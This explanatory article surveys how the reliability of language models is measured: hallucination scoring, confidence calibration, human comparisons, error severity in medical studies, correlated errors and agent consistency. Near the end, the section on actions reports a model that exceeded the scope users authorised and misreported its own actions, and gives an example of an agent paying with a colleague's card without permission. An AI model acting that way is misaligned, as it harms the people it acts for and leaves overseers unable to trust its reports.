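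Ordinary accuracy is the case where t is 0. Some exams for people have long penalized wrong answers, including India's JEE for engineering colleges and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want such penalties in the main benchmarks because they expect developers to pay less attention to separate hallucination tests. They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does in actual use, and that this harm varies too much between users for a general benchmark to reflect it.

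Guessing is mathematically the best strategy under accuracy scoring, but this does not establish how much of today's hallucination comes from developers pursuing such scores. Another plausible cause is training on people's ratings of answers. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, cite evidence that raters prefer answers without expressions of uncertainty. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less so afterwards, which fits either explanation.

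OpenAI's web article on *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Oumi also used to test Google. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini (older) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right, among questions answered | 46% | 24% |
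| Points per 100 questions if an error costs one point | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors as the newer model. The newer model also seems to have declined the questions it was more likely to get wrong. If it knew about as much as o4-mini and had declined half the questions at random, it would have got only about 12% right. Even so, more of its answers were wrong than right, and a program that always declined would have beaten both models with a score of 0. Neither model had been told about a penalty for wrong answers, and both might have declined more often if they had been.

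Abstention has not risen consistently in models released since then. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), fifteen models had to choose an answer and state the probability that it was right. The Claude and Gemini 3.1 models almost never declined to answer, but stated low confidence when unsure. OpenAI's models and the older Gemini 2.5 models declined more often, mainly on questions about the exact words of a book, but most of those refusals concerned copyright. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't always show that a model recognises what it doesn't know.

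### Where a model's confidence comes from

There are several ways to get a confidence figure from a model, and they can give very different results for the same answer.

Token probabilities show how likely a model rates each possible next piece of text, or token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" before the software picks one. For open questions, they can have the model write an answer, ask it whether the answer is true, and read off the probability of "true". Ordinary users rarely see these figures, and many companies don't provide them.

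Stated confidence is a number or phrase that a model writes when asked how sure it is. Anyone can ask for it, but it is generated text like the rest of the answer. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that some researchers suspect stated confidence imitates how people express confidence in the training text more than it reflects the model's own uncertainty.

Agreement between samples requires asking the same question several times. If eight of ten answers name the same city, the confidence is 80%. Steyvers and Peters note that one psychological theory explains human confidence similarly, as the consistency of the candidate answers that come to mind. The three different dates for Kalai's birthday would have shown that model's uncertainty. But the method takes several times as much computation, and it fails if a model has learned a popular misconception and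 repeats it every time.

Written reasoning is one reason the figures disagree. If a model writes "therefore the answer should be C" and then gives its final answer, the probability of "C" will be close to 100%, however weak the reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, had planned to test token probabilities against accuracy and ran into this problem. Even without written reasoning, researchers have to decide whether to measure confidence as a share of the total probability or of the probability given to valid options. If a model gives "B" a probability of 30%, "C" 10% and words such as "The" the remaining 60%, its confidence in B is 30% by the first definition and 75% by the second. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found that switching between these definitions changed the ECE by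 0.149 on average. In one case it fell from 0.891 to 0.066 with no change to the model.

They also compared stated confidence with token probabilities on the same questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options. Their five main models, all small enough to run on a single graphics card, got 16% to 29% right. The models' stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points higher than their token confidence. On easier benchmarks, stated confidence was often no worse than token confidence.

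*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tested several models on 2,487 questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination. The models nearly always stated confidence above 80%, whether they were right or wrong. Their token probabilities were also high, with a median of 100% for GPT-4, but were more often above 80% for right answers than for wrong ones. Steyvers and Peters report that in earlier studies, too, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. But Michael and colleagues found stated confidence slightly better calibrated than token probabilities in GPT-4o and two Llama models. These findings are compatible, because a confidence measure can match accuracy more closely on average and still be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

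The way a user asks also affects how confident a model says it is. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) told models to answer as an expert, as a layperson or as someone of a particular race, gender or age. The models' stated confidence shifted in line with stereotypes, but their accuracy stayed the same. The researchers reduced overconfidence by asking for confidence first and for the answer separately, perhaps because the model is then not rating an answer it has already given.

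A more accurate model's confidence is not necessarily a better guide to which of its answers are right. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, ChatGPT-5 was the most accurate of eight chatbots, but its confidence was not significantly related to whether it was right, so a neurologist could not have used that confidence to decide which answers to check.

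### People and models on the same tasks

People are often overconfident too. They are overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Michael and colleagues looked for this effect in eleven models, the newest from 2025. Over six sets of questions, the models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy 79%. In one set, LifeEval, a model is given a person's sex and minimum age, predicts the age at death, and states the probability that the prediction is within a certain number of years. American life tables supply the true probability. For predictions within one year, the models stated an average probability of 34.2%, when the true figure was 9.6%. For predictions within twenty years, they stated 80.5%, when the true figure was 92.0%.

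Part of this effect needs no psychological explanation. If confidence falls by less than accuracy when questions get harder, the gap between them must grow. A test designer can therefore make the same model or person look overconfident by choosing harder questions, or underconfident by choosing easier ones. A fair comparison requires giving models and people the same questions. Michael and colleagues tested no people, but Xu and colleagues found three older models less sensitive to difficulty than people are.

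*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people and chatbots on the same five tasks. Both groups predicted American football results and Oscar winners, identified quick sketches, and answered two sets of two-option questions, one on trivia that is hard to look up and one about an unnamed university. They stated their confidence after each answer. The table shows the AUROC for each group.

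| Task | People | ChatGPT | Gemini (Bard for football) | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 | – | – |
| Oscars | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.58 | – | – |
| Sketches | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 | – | – |
| Trivia | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| University | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

ChatGPT did significantly better than people on the Oscars, as did three of the four models on the trivia and Gemini on the university questions. Most of the scores are poor for everyone, partly because of the tasks. People got 11.5 of the 22 trivia questions right on average, about what they would get by chance, and if every answer is a guess, no answer deserves more confidence than another. The sketches were the only task on which people could usually tell when they were right. When the researchers calculated the AUROC separately for each participant, people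 beat ChatGPT on the sketches, 0.83 to 0.77.

The participants also estimated how many answers they had got right, which gives a simple measure of calibration. On the trivia, people's estimates were wrong by 3.7 questions on average, Claude Sonnet's by 1.4 and Gemini's by 6.7. On the 30 university questions, people were off by 4.3, Sonnet by 1.5 and ChatGPT by 6.6. Whether models or people are better calibrated here depends on the model.

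Some of the error in such estimates is due to chance. In the football study, people's estimates missed their actual success rate by 15.7 percentage points on average, and ChatGPT's by 9.4. A forecaster who has a 60% chance of being right on each of 14 games, and who correctly estimates 60%, will still miss by about ten points in an average week. ChatGPT could hardly have done better, although nine weeks of predictions are not much evidence.

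People learned more from doing the sketch task than ChatGPT or Gemini did. On average, people expected to identify 13.1 of 20 sketches, identified 12.4, and afterwards estimated that they had identified 12.9. ChatGPT expected 13.2, identified 12.5, and afterwards estimated 16.1. Gemini identified fewer than one on average but afterwards estimated 14.4. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, only the people seemed able to adjust their expectations. That fits the sketch results but not the trivia results, where both Claude models' estimates became more accurate and people's did not.

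Experienced quiz players give a stronger human comparison. For *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) held live matches in which 17 teams competed against one another and against GPT-4, GPT-4o and a smaller model, Mistral-7B. A moderator read out clues that got easier, and a team could interrupt at any time to answer. A right answer earned ten points but a wrong one could lose five, so a team had to judge when it knew enough. On one question, GPT-4o interrupted early with the wrong answer, "Rodin statues", while the human team waited and correctly answered "Van Gogh self-portraits". Sung and colleagues conclude that people were less accurate than the models overall but generally better calibrated, and that GPT-4 and GPT-4o interrupted with wrong answers much more often than people did.

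The design favoured people in two ways. Writers could see GPT-3.5's guesses as they composed the questions, and were encouraged to include clues that led it to give confident wrong answers. Sung and colleagues also used older, easier questions to set the confidence level at which each model interrupted, which may partly explain why the models interrupted too early. The matches still show that good players can recognise misleading clues that these models could not, but they do not show how often such clues occur in ordinary questions.

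*ConfidenceBench* tested newer models but only one human, a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. The 200 questions covered spatial reasoning, calculations, exact words from books, and facts that only someone who had been there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

| | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 |
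| Volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not the highest | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | – | 0.367 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out that two models beat the volunteer, but a difference of 0.002 from one person is no evidence about people in general. The volunteer's score is impressive for someone with so many wrong answers. Stating 70.5% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.208, so varying the confidence halved it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, stating 82.7% every time would have given 0.143, and varying it brought a smaller improvement. The internet may have helped the volunteer here, because someone who has found the right page of a book is sure of the answer and someone who has run out of time knows that she is guessing. Five of the fifteen models scored worse than a guesser who always states 25% (0.1875).

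Larger models in this test had better Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models did not always score better than older ones, since Flash-Lite did worse than the previous generation. None of these comparisons between people and models includes the leading models of autumn 2026, and they test few experts in their own field. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* did test many, and found that both neuroscientists and models were right more often when they were more confident. It took the models' confidence from the probabilities they assigned to text, which a scientist chatting with a model would not see.

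### How readers judge a model's confidence

Most users never ask for a probability, so they have to judge from the prose how likely an answer is to be right. In the experiments for *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), people made this judgment about models' answers to multiple-choice and short questions. According to Cash and colleagues, they were more confident in the answers than the models' token probabilities warranted. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes that longer explanations raised their confidence further without a matching gain in accuracy. A model can therefore have useful information about its own uncertainty that never reaches the reader.

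Words such as "likely" convey confidence imperfectly. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people take the same expression to mean a higher probability when it describes a common event rather than a rare one, and when the consequences are more severe. "A reaction to this drug is possible" may thus sound more probable if the reaction is fatal than if it is a mild rash. Models translate such expressions into numbers much as people do on average, but earlier research described in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* found that they assign a higher number when the expression accompanies a claim they rate as true. If a colleague writes that something is "likely" and the model rates it as false, the model's summary of the message may understate how sure the colleague was.

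A human adviser's hesitation can be a sign of doubt, but a chatbot may be slow only because its server is busy or its answer is longer. Steyvers and Peters add that people without expertise in a subject are worse at judging other people's expertise, so they may rely more on superficial features such as length. Cash and colleagues also cite an experiment by Colombatto and Fleming in which people judged an AI system to be more confident than a person, even when both gave the same answer.

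## Kinds of error: cost, detectability and correlation

A misspelt name in a hospital letter is a nuisance, but it counts as one error in a measure of accuracy, the same as a misplaced decimal point in a dose, which can kill. Someone who knows that an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong therefore still doesn't know how much harm a mistake could do.

To compare answerers by the harm they do, we can calculate the expected loss. This means multiplying the frequency of each type of error (f) by its severity (s), the harm that one such error does, and adding up the results:

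expected loss = f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + …

Suppose a person and a model each handle 1,000 cases, and that a minor error costs 1 and a grave one costs 100.

| | Minor errors | Grave errors | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 58 | 2 | 94% | 58 + 200 = 258 |
| Model | 14 | 6 | 98% | 14 + 600 = 614 |

The model makes a third as many errors but does more than twice as much damage. This result depends on how much worse a grave error is than a minor one. If a grave error does s times as much damage, the person's total is 58 + 2s and the model's is 14 + 6s, so the model is the better choice only when s is below 11. If s is 100, the model would do less damage than the person only if it made no more than two grave errors in 1,000 cases.

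A developer can measure how often a model makes each type of error, but how much harm an error does depends on the user. A wrong date in a contract summary is harmless to someone who only wants the gist, but could be ruinous to someone who relies on it to give notice on time.

### Severity in three medical studies

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) graded advice from models and physicians by the harm it could do. They extended the study in 2026. They based 100 cases on real messages in which Stanford physicians had asked a specialist for advice. For each case, three physicians rated every plausible action (4,249 across all cases) on a scale from 1 (following this advice could do severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could do severe harm). In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted badly to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug. GPT-5.5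 recommended cancelling the next dose and sending her urgently to an allergy specialist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended giving the next dose more slowly and with protective medication. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one.

Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

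For comparison, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six of the cases. The score combined the share of a plan's advice that was appropriate with the share of all the appropriate advice that the plan included. Mild, moderate and severe errors had weights of 1, 8 and 24. Even physicians who could consult GPT-5.4 scored below many of the AI systems working alone. Unlike the model in the 1,000-case example, these systems still did better than the physicians when errors were weighted by severity. But the combined score does not show how often the physicians' plans could have done severe harm. The grading was also strict, and often counted an action as omitted if the plan implied it without stating it.

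The weights are also open to question. Wu and colleagues chose them because they kept the ranking of the models stable, not because anyone had found a severe harm to be 24 times as bad as a mild one. In the 1,000-case example, the person would have the lower loss if a grave error had a weight of 24 (106 against the model's 158), but the model would have the lower loss if the weight were 8 (62 against the person's 74).

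In two other studies, physicians graded documents for harm without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) covers 100 hospital stays in San Francisco and a model from 2024 or earlier. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 256 patients treated for acute poisoning at a Chinese hospital. Both studies used a scale from 0 to 7, on which 4 means that an error could do permanent harm.

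| | Errors per document | Average harm per error | Average harm per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries: model | 2.91 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| Discharge summaries: physicians | 1.82 | 1.34 | 0.36 |
| Poisoning records: DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.56 | 1.38 | 0.82 |
| Poisoning records: GPT-5.1 | 2.31 | 1.35 | 0.71 |
| Poisoning records: physicians | 1.38 | 1.32 | 0.45 |

The average error was about equally harmful whoever made it, so in these studies the number of errors was a fair guide to the harm. The graders' marks for writing quality were a worse guide, since DeepSeek's records got the highest marks (24.14 out of 25, against 23.86 for the physicians') despite containing almost twice as many errors as the physicians'.

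Averages on such a scale can hide the worst errors. Zhu and colleagues' scale runs from mild, passing discomfort at 1 to possible death at 7, so an average treats one possible death as equal to seven cases of discomfort. Counting the grave errors separately is better, but there are usually very few of them. In the discharge summaries, 6 of the model's errors and 5 of the physicians' scored 4 or more. In the poisoning study, 8 of DeepSeek's records, 5 of GPT-5.1's and 2 of the physicians' scored that high.

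Zhu and colleagues report that the three groups differed significantly in the number of high-harm records but not in average harm. Their figures support the opposite conclusions. Recalculating the test statistic (F) for average harm from the published averages gives about 12.6 instead of the reported 0.97, which is far more than chance would explain. The high-harm records were split 8, 5 and 2 among the groups, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in six.

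This problem affects most attempts to calculate an expected loss. In the 1,000-case example, grave errors account for 98% of the model's loss, but the model and the person made only eight of them in total. Two equally dangerous answerers who made eight grave errors between them would split them 6 to 2 or more unevenly 29% of the time. A test can therefore be large enough to show that a model is more accurate but far too small to show that it does less harm.

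Counts of hallucinations have the same weakness as counts of errors. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics. In 45 questions, they named something that does not exist, so any detailed answer had to be invented. They sorted the inventions by severity, because a made-up reference and a made-up treatment protocol would lead a dentist to do very different things.

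### Why familiar checks can miss a model's errors

The models in the poisoning study did not invent more than the physicians. DeepSeek's records averaged 0.26 fabrications and the physicians' 0.28. They differed mostly in omissions, with an average of 1.62 in DeepSeek's records and 0.68 in the physicians'. Omissions also made up more than 80% of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' study. An omission is hard to notice because an incomplete answer looks complete to a reader who doesn't already know what is missing. A reader can at least check a wrong statement that comes with a source, although Google's overviews often lacked adequate support even when they were correct.

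Institutions have many ways to guard against human errors. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) give the examples of casinos, which rotate dealers because people make mistakes if they do one task for too long, and hospitals, where staff write on the limb before an operation and count the instruments afterwards. Such checks work because human errors are fairly predictable. People make more errors when they are tired or distracted, and in subjects they know little about. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and may admit to not knowing the answer.

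Supervisors use this predictability to save time. A law firm might read everything a new lawyer writes for the first six months, and after that only the work on difficult cases. This is reasonable because a lawyer who can argue a complicated appeal will almost certainly name the right court on the first page.

Schneier and Sanders argue that a model's errors are instead scattered across easy and hard subjects, and that its prose is just as confident when it is wrong. If so, the firm's policy would fail. A model could handle the appeal brilliantly and still name the wrong court, and the partner who reads only the difficult cases would miss the same error in a simple one.

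Errors are not scattered as evenly as Schneier and Sanders claim. In a 2024 *Nature* article, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that, across several families of language models, questions that were easy for people were generally easier for the models too. But they found no level of difficulty low enough that the models made no errors or that people could be trusted to notice them, even with larger models that companies had trained further to follow instructions. Checking only the hard cases would therefore still miss some errors.

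The researchers later published dozens of examples of similar faults in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hand-picked examples show that a fault exists but not how common it is, and those models are now two years old. Wu and colleagues' 2026 results are better evidence that the problem persists. Many of the omissions they counted concerned advice to the patient and follow-up appointments, which are rarely the hardest part of a case. Wu and colleagues add that generalist physicians may leave these out too, because they do not see them as their job.

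Schellaert doubts that users can make up for such errors by checking. In AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, he argues that people rely on models too much and fail to recognise wrong answers on questions of varying difficulty. People may also overlook a colleague's errors, so a comparison needs to establish whether they overlook more of the model's.

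The poisoning records illustrate the difference. Typical mistakes by the physicians were confusing milligrams with grams and copying "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs) as "pericardial effusion" (fluid around the heart). Hospitals know about these mistakes, and a pharmacist will probably question a dose a thousand times too high. DeepSeek's record of a patient with depression attributed a scratch on the arm to a skin disease that the notes did not mention. The scratch could have been a sign of self-harm, and hospitals do not routinely check for invented skin diseases.

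Detectability can be included in the expected loss. If d is the chance that somebody catches an error of a given type before it does harm, and a caught error costs nothing, then

expected loss = f₁s₁(1 − d₁) + f₂s₂(1 − d₂) + …

In the 1,000-case example, suppose the usual checks catch half of the person's grave errors and none of the minor ones. The person's loss then falls from 258 to 158. The checks would have to catch 76% of the model's grave errors to bring its loss down to the same level (14 + 600 × 0.24 = 158). If they catch only a quarter, the model's loss is 464, almost three times the person's.

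New checks could raise d for models. A hospital could check each plan against a list of required items, as its surgeons count instruments. This would catch many omissions, whether a person or a model made them. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question several times in slightly different words and combining the answers. People would soon find such repetition annoying. Repeated questioning, like confidence based on agreement between samples, works only for errors that vary from one attempt to the next.

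### When several reviewers make the same mistake

A second opinion is useful only if the second reviewer can be right when the first is wrong. Suppose three reviewers are each right 90% of the time and decide by majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three reviewers are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, so the second and third reviewers add nothing. Most groups are somewhere in between. If half of each reviewer's errors have a cause that misleads all three, such as a mistake in a standard textbook, the majority is wrong about 5.8% of the time.

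When nobody compares answers, correlation leaves the average number of errors unchanged but makes it more likely that many occur together. Suppose each doctor has a 1% chance of having learned the wrong dose of a drug. Among forty doctors who learned independently, an average of 0.4 will have it wrong, and it is practically impossible that all forty will. If a model has the same 1% chance, the average for forty copies is also 0.4, but there is a 1% chance that all forty recommend the wrong dose. A health service can cope with one doctor's mistake more easily than with a mistake in every clinic at once.

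Measuring shared errors is harder than it sounds. Two accurate answerers will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), Geirhos and colleagues therefore used error consistency, a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If the answerers have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and their errors are independent, the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong will be about

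c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

If the actual share is c_obs, the error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 0 means that the errors overlap as much as chance would predict, a negative κ means that they overlap less, and a κ of 1 means that the two answerers are wrong on exactly the same questions. Suppose two models each get 900 of 1,000 questions right, and 55 of their errors are on the same questions. Each is wrong alone on 45 questions, so they are both right or both wrong on the other 910. Chance would predict 820, so κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

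Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to people and image-recognition networks classifying 160 line drawings. Networks that were more accurate on a standard collection of photographs did not make more human-like errors on the drawings.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that κ treats two different wrong answers as agreement. If one model names Lyon as the capital of France and another names Marseille, a user can see that at least one is wrong, but if both name Lyon, the second answer seems to confirm the first. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, uses the probabilities each model assigns to the options to calculate the chance that both would choose the same one, then corrects for accuracy much as κ does. By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

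Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each model had picked one of the three wrong options at random. Among 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models matched more often, even when different companies had made them. After adjusting for accuracy and other features, two models from the same company matched only about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies, so getting a second opinion from another company's model may help less than one would hope.

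These figures probably overstate how much the models have in common. On many multiple-choice questions, one wrong option is much more tempting than the others, and people answering independently would also tend to choose it. Faulty answer keys also inflate the overlap, because models that know the right answer are all marked wrong for giving it. This could help explain why the overlap grows with accuracy. Kim and colleagues did not give the questions to people, so their results show that models' errors are far from independent, but not that they are more alike than people's. Wenger and Kenett (2025), whom Kim and colleagues cite, did compare models with people on creative tasks, and found that models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did.

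Overlap also affects models that grade other models. Goel and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B to judge the answers of two models without an answer key. It rated as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher marks, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

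In some uses, shared errors affect the same people each time. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real CVs, in which up to 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been unsuitable, in which case the firms were right to reject them. But an applicant whom the models underrate has little chance of an interview at any firm.

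Newer evidence suggests that models still differ enough for one to usefully review another's work. In 2026 Wu and colleagues had models revise medical advice, and plans scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average when a model reviewed another model's work than when it reviewed its own. Which model reviewed last mattered more than the mixture of models, and some combinations did worse than the best model alone.

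### What people share, and what is easier to fix

People's errors are not independent either. Doctors read the same textbooks, attend the same few medical schools and face the same misleading symptoms. In *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes*, a model had to identify from doctors' notes which part of the body was due for radiation. It was about as accurate as a medical physicist (92.3% against 91.3%) and less accurate than a radiation oncologist (97.1%). The model failed on eight notes, and on four of them at least one of the two people also made an error. Some of the notes were hard for anyone to interpret, for example because the plan still depended on test results. Eight failures are too few to estimate how much models' and people's errors overlap in general, but they show that a human reviewer isn't a fully independent check on a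 model.

Shared errors also have the advantage that once somebody finds the mistake, every copy can be corrected, as Babbage's critics recognised with printed tables. If forty doctors have learned the wrong dose, somebody has to reach all forty, and some will forget the correction. A company can change its model once, or add the right dose to the instructions that every copy receives. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and agreement among forty copies gives nobody a reason to look. The company also has to check that the change hasn't introduced new errors.

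### Actions

A wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it, so there is often time to check it. But an AI agent, a model that can run programs or send messages by itself, may do harm before anyone checks its work. How serious its errors are depends largely on what it can access. A test that scores only the end result can miss these errors. For example, it would give full marks to an agent that booked the right flight but paid with a colleague's credit card without permission.

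In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, reportedly because in internal tests it had become better at completing complex tasks but did not reliably stay within the scope users had authorised (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*). Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that in some tests the model reported its own actions inaccurately. This would make such errors harder to detect and potentially more harmful.

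## From a high average to dependable performance

A company that uses an AI agent to process refunds needs it to handle thousands of similar requests correctly, however customers phrase them. An average score from one benchmark run does not show how often the agent would get the same request right twice.

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, then

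pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

For a whole benchmark, researchers calculate these chances for each task and average them. Suppose two models average 80%. The steady model always solves the same 80% of the tasks and always fails the rest, while the variable model has an 80% chance of solving each task.

| | Steady model | Variable model |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| At least one of five attempts succeeds (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |
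| All five attempts succeed (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |

A programmer with an automatic test for each solution would choose the variable model, because she can rerun it whenever the test fails. A company that pays refunds without checking them should prefer the steady model, especially if it can find out which requests the model gets wrong.

Real models fall somewhere in between. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models repeatedly on 100 short brainteasers, such as whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, was right 80.3% of the time and answered 74.0% of the questions correctly in every run. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the paper also reports 300 responses per model, or three per question, and its category scores are possible only with three runs. Over three runs, a variable model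 with the same average would be right every time on only 52% of the questions, so Opus 4.6 was much closer to the steady model.

The difference can still change a ranking. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a higher average than GPT-5.4 (74.3% versus 70.7%), but GPT-5.4 was right every time on more questions (63% versus 58%).

HealthDay (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether more than 700 scientific claims were true, repeating the same prompt ten times for each claim. ChatGPT was right about 80% of the time, but on several claims it answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

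### Long jobs

Repetition also matters within a single job. If a job has 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of success, and one failure ruins the result, the job succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. For the job to succeed 99% of the time, each step would need a success rate of about 99.99%.

Errors in real jobs are often not independent. At 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step job contains one error on average. If an agent gets every step wrong in one job out of 100 because it misread the instructions, and makes no other errors, 99% of its jobs succeed. If it instead makes exactly one error in every job, none of them succeeds. Accuracy per step is the same in both cases, so that figure alone is not enough to calculate how often long jobs succeed.

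The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects errors. If a check catches nine in ten errors and the agent redoes those steps, only about 0.1% of steps stay wrong, and about 90% of jobs succeed instead of 37%. People complete long projects in much the same way, by noticing and fixing their mistakes.

Correction helps more in some kinds of work than in others. A program that won't run usually produces an error message, but a wrong figure copied from a contract doesn't. Some steps are also hard to undo. An agent can rewrite a draft but cannot unsend an email. It can return to the original documents if it has kept them, whereas the HP-15C calculator could not recover the number 10 once it had rounded a root to 1.

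### Measuring reliability in agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They looked at how engineers certify aircraft, nuclear reactors, cars and railways, and found four recurring concerns.

| Dimension | Question | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Success or failure, choice and order of actions, cost |
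| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Accuracy with reworded instructions, failing tools and altered data formats |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration, discrimination and Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Violations such as unauthorised changes or wrong charges |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

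(2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five runs, or in none, scores 1 for consistency. An agent that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1, so an agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Predictability is 1 minus the Brier score. The overall reliability score is the average of these three scores.

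Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety as

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of the violations)

They leave it out of the overall score, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

In the preprint, Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the key.

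Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also had GPT-4o reword each instruction five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed the names and formats of data. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model checked for rule violations. Where possible, the researchers set the models to choose the most likely word every time. Some variation remains even then, for example because busy servers group and round calculations differently. Agents in ordinary use would probably vary more.

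Calibration improved noticeably in newer models, and rule violations became rarer, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violations. Consistency improved little. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which matters if an agent is interrupted after charging a card but before checking the stock. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but mostly got worse on GAIA. Most agents coped well with failing tools, but rewording the instructions caused more trouble, which is odd because a paraphrase seems a much smaller disturbance than a server error.

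Removing the faulty τ-bench tasks raised accuracy for all the models, and it improved calibration more than any other aspect of reliability. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is rightly confident in its solution looks overconfident. Consistency did not reliably improve, perhaps because an agent that gives the same right answer five times is just as consistent even if all five are scored as wrong.

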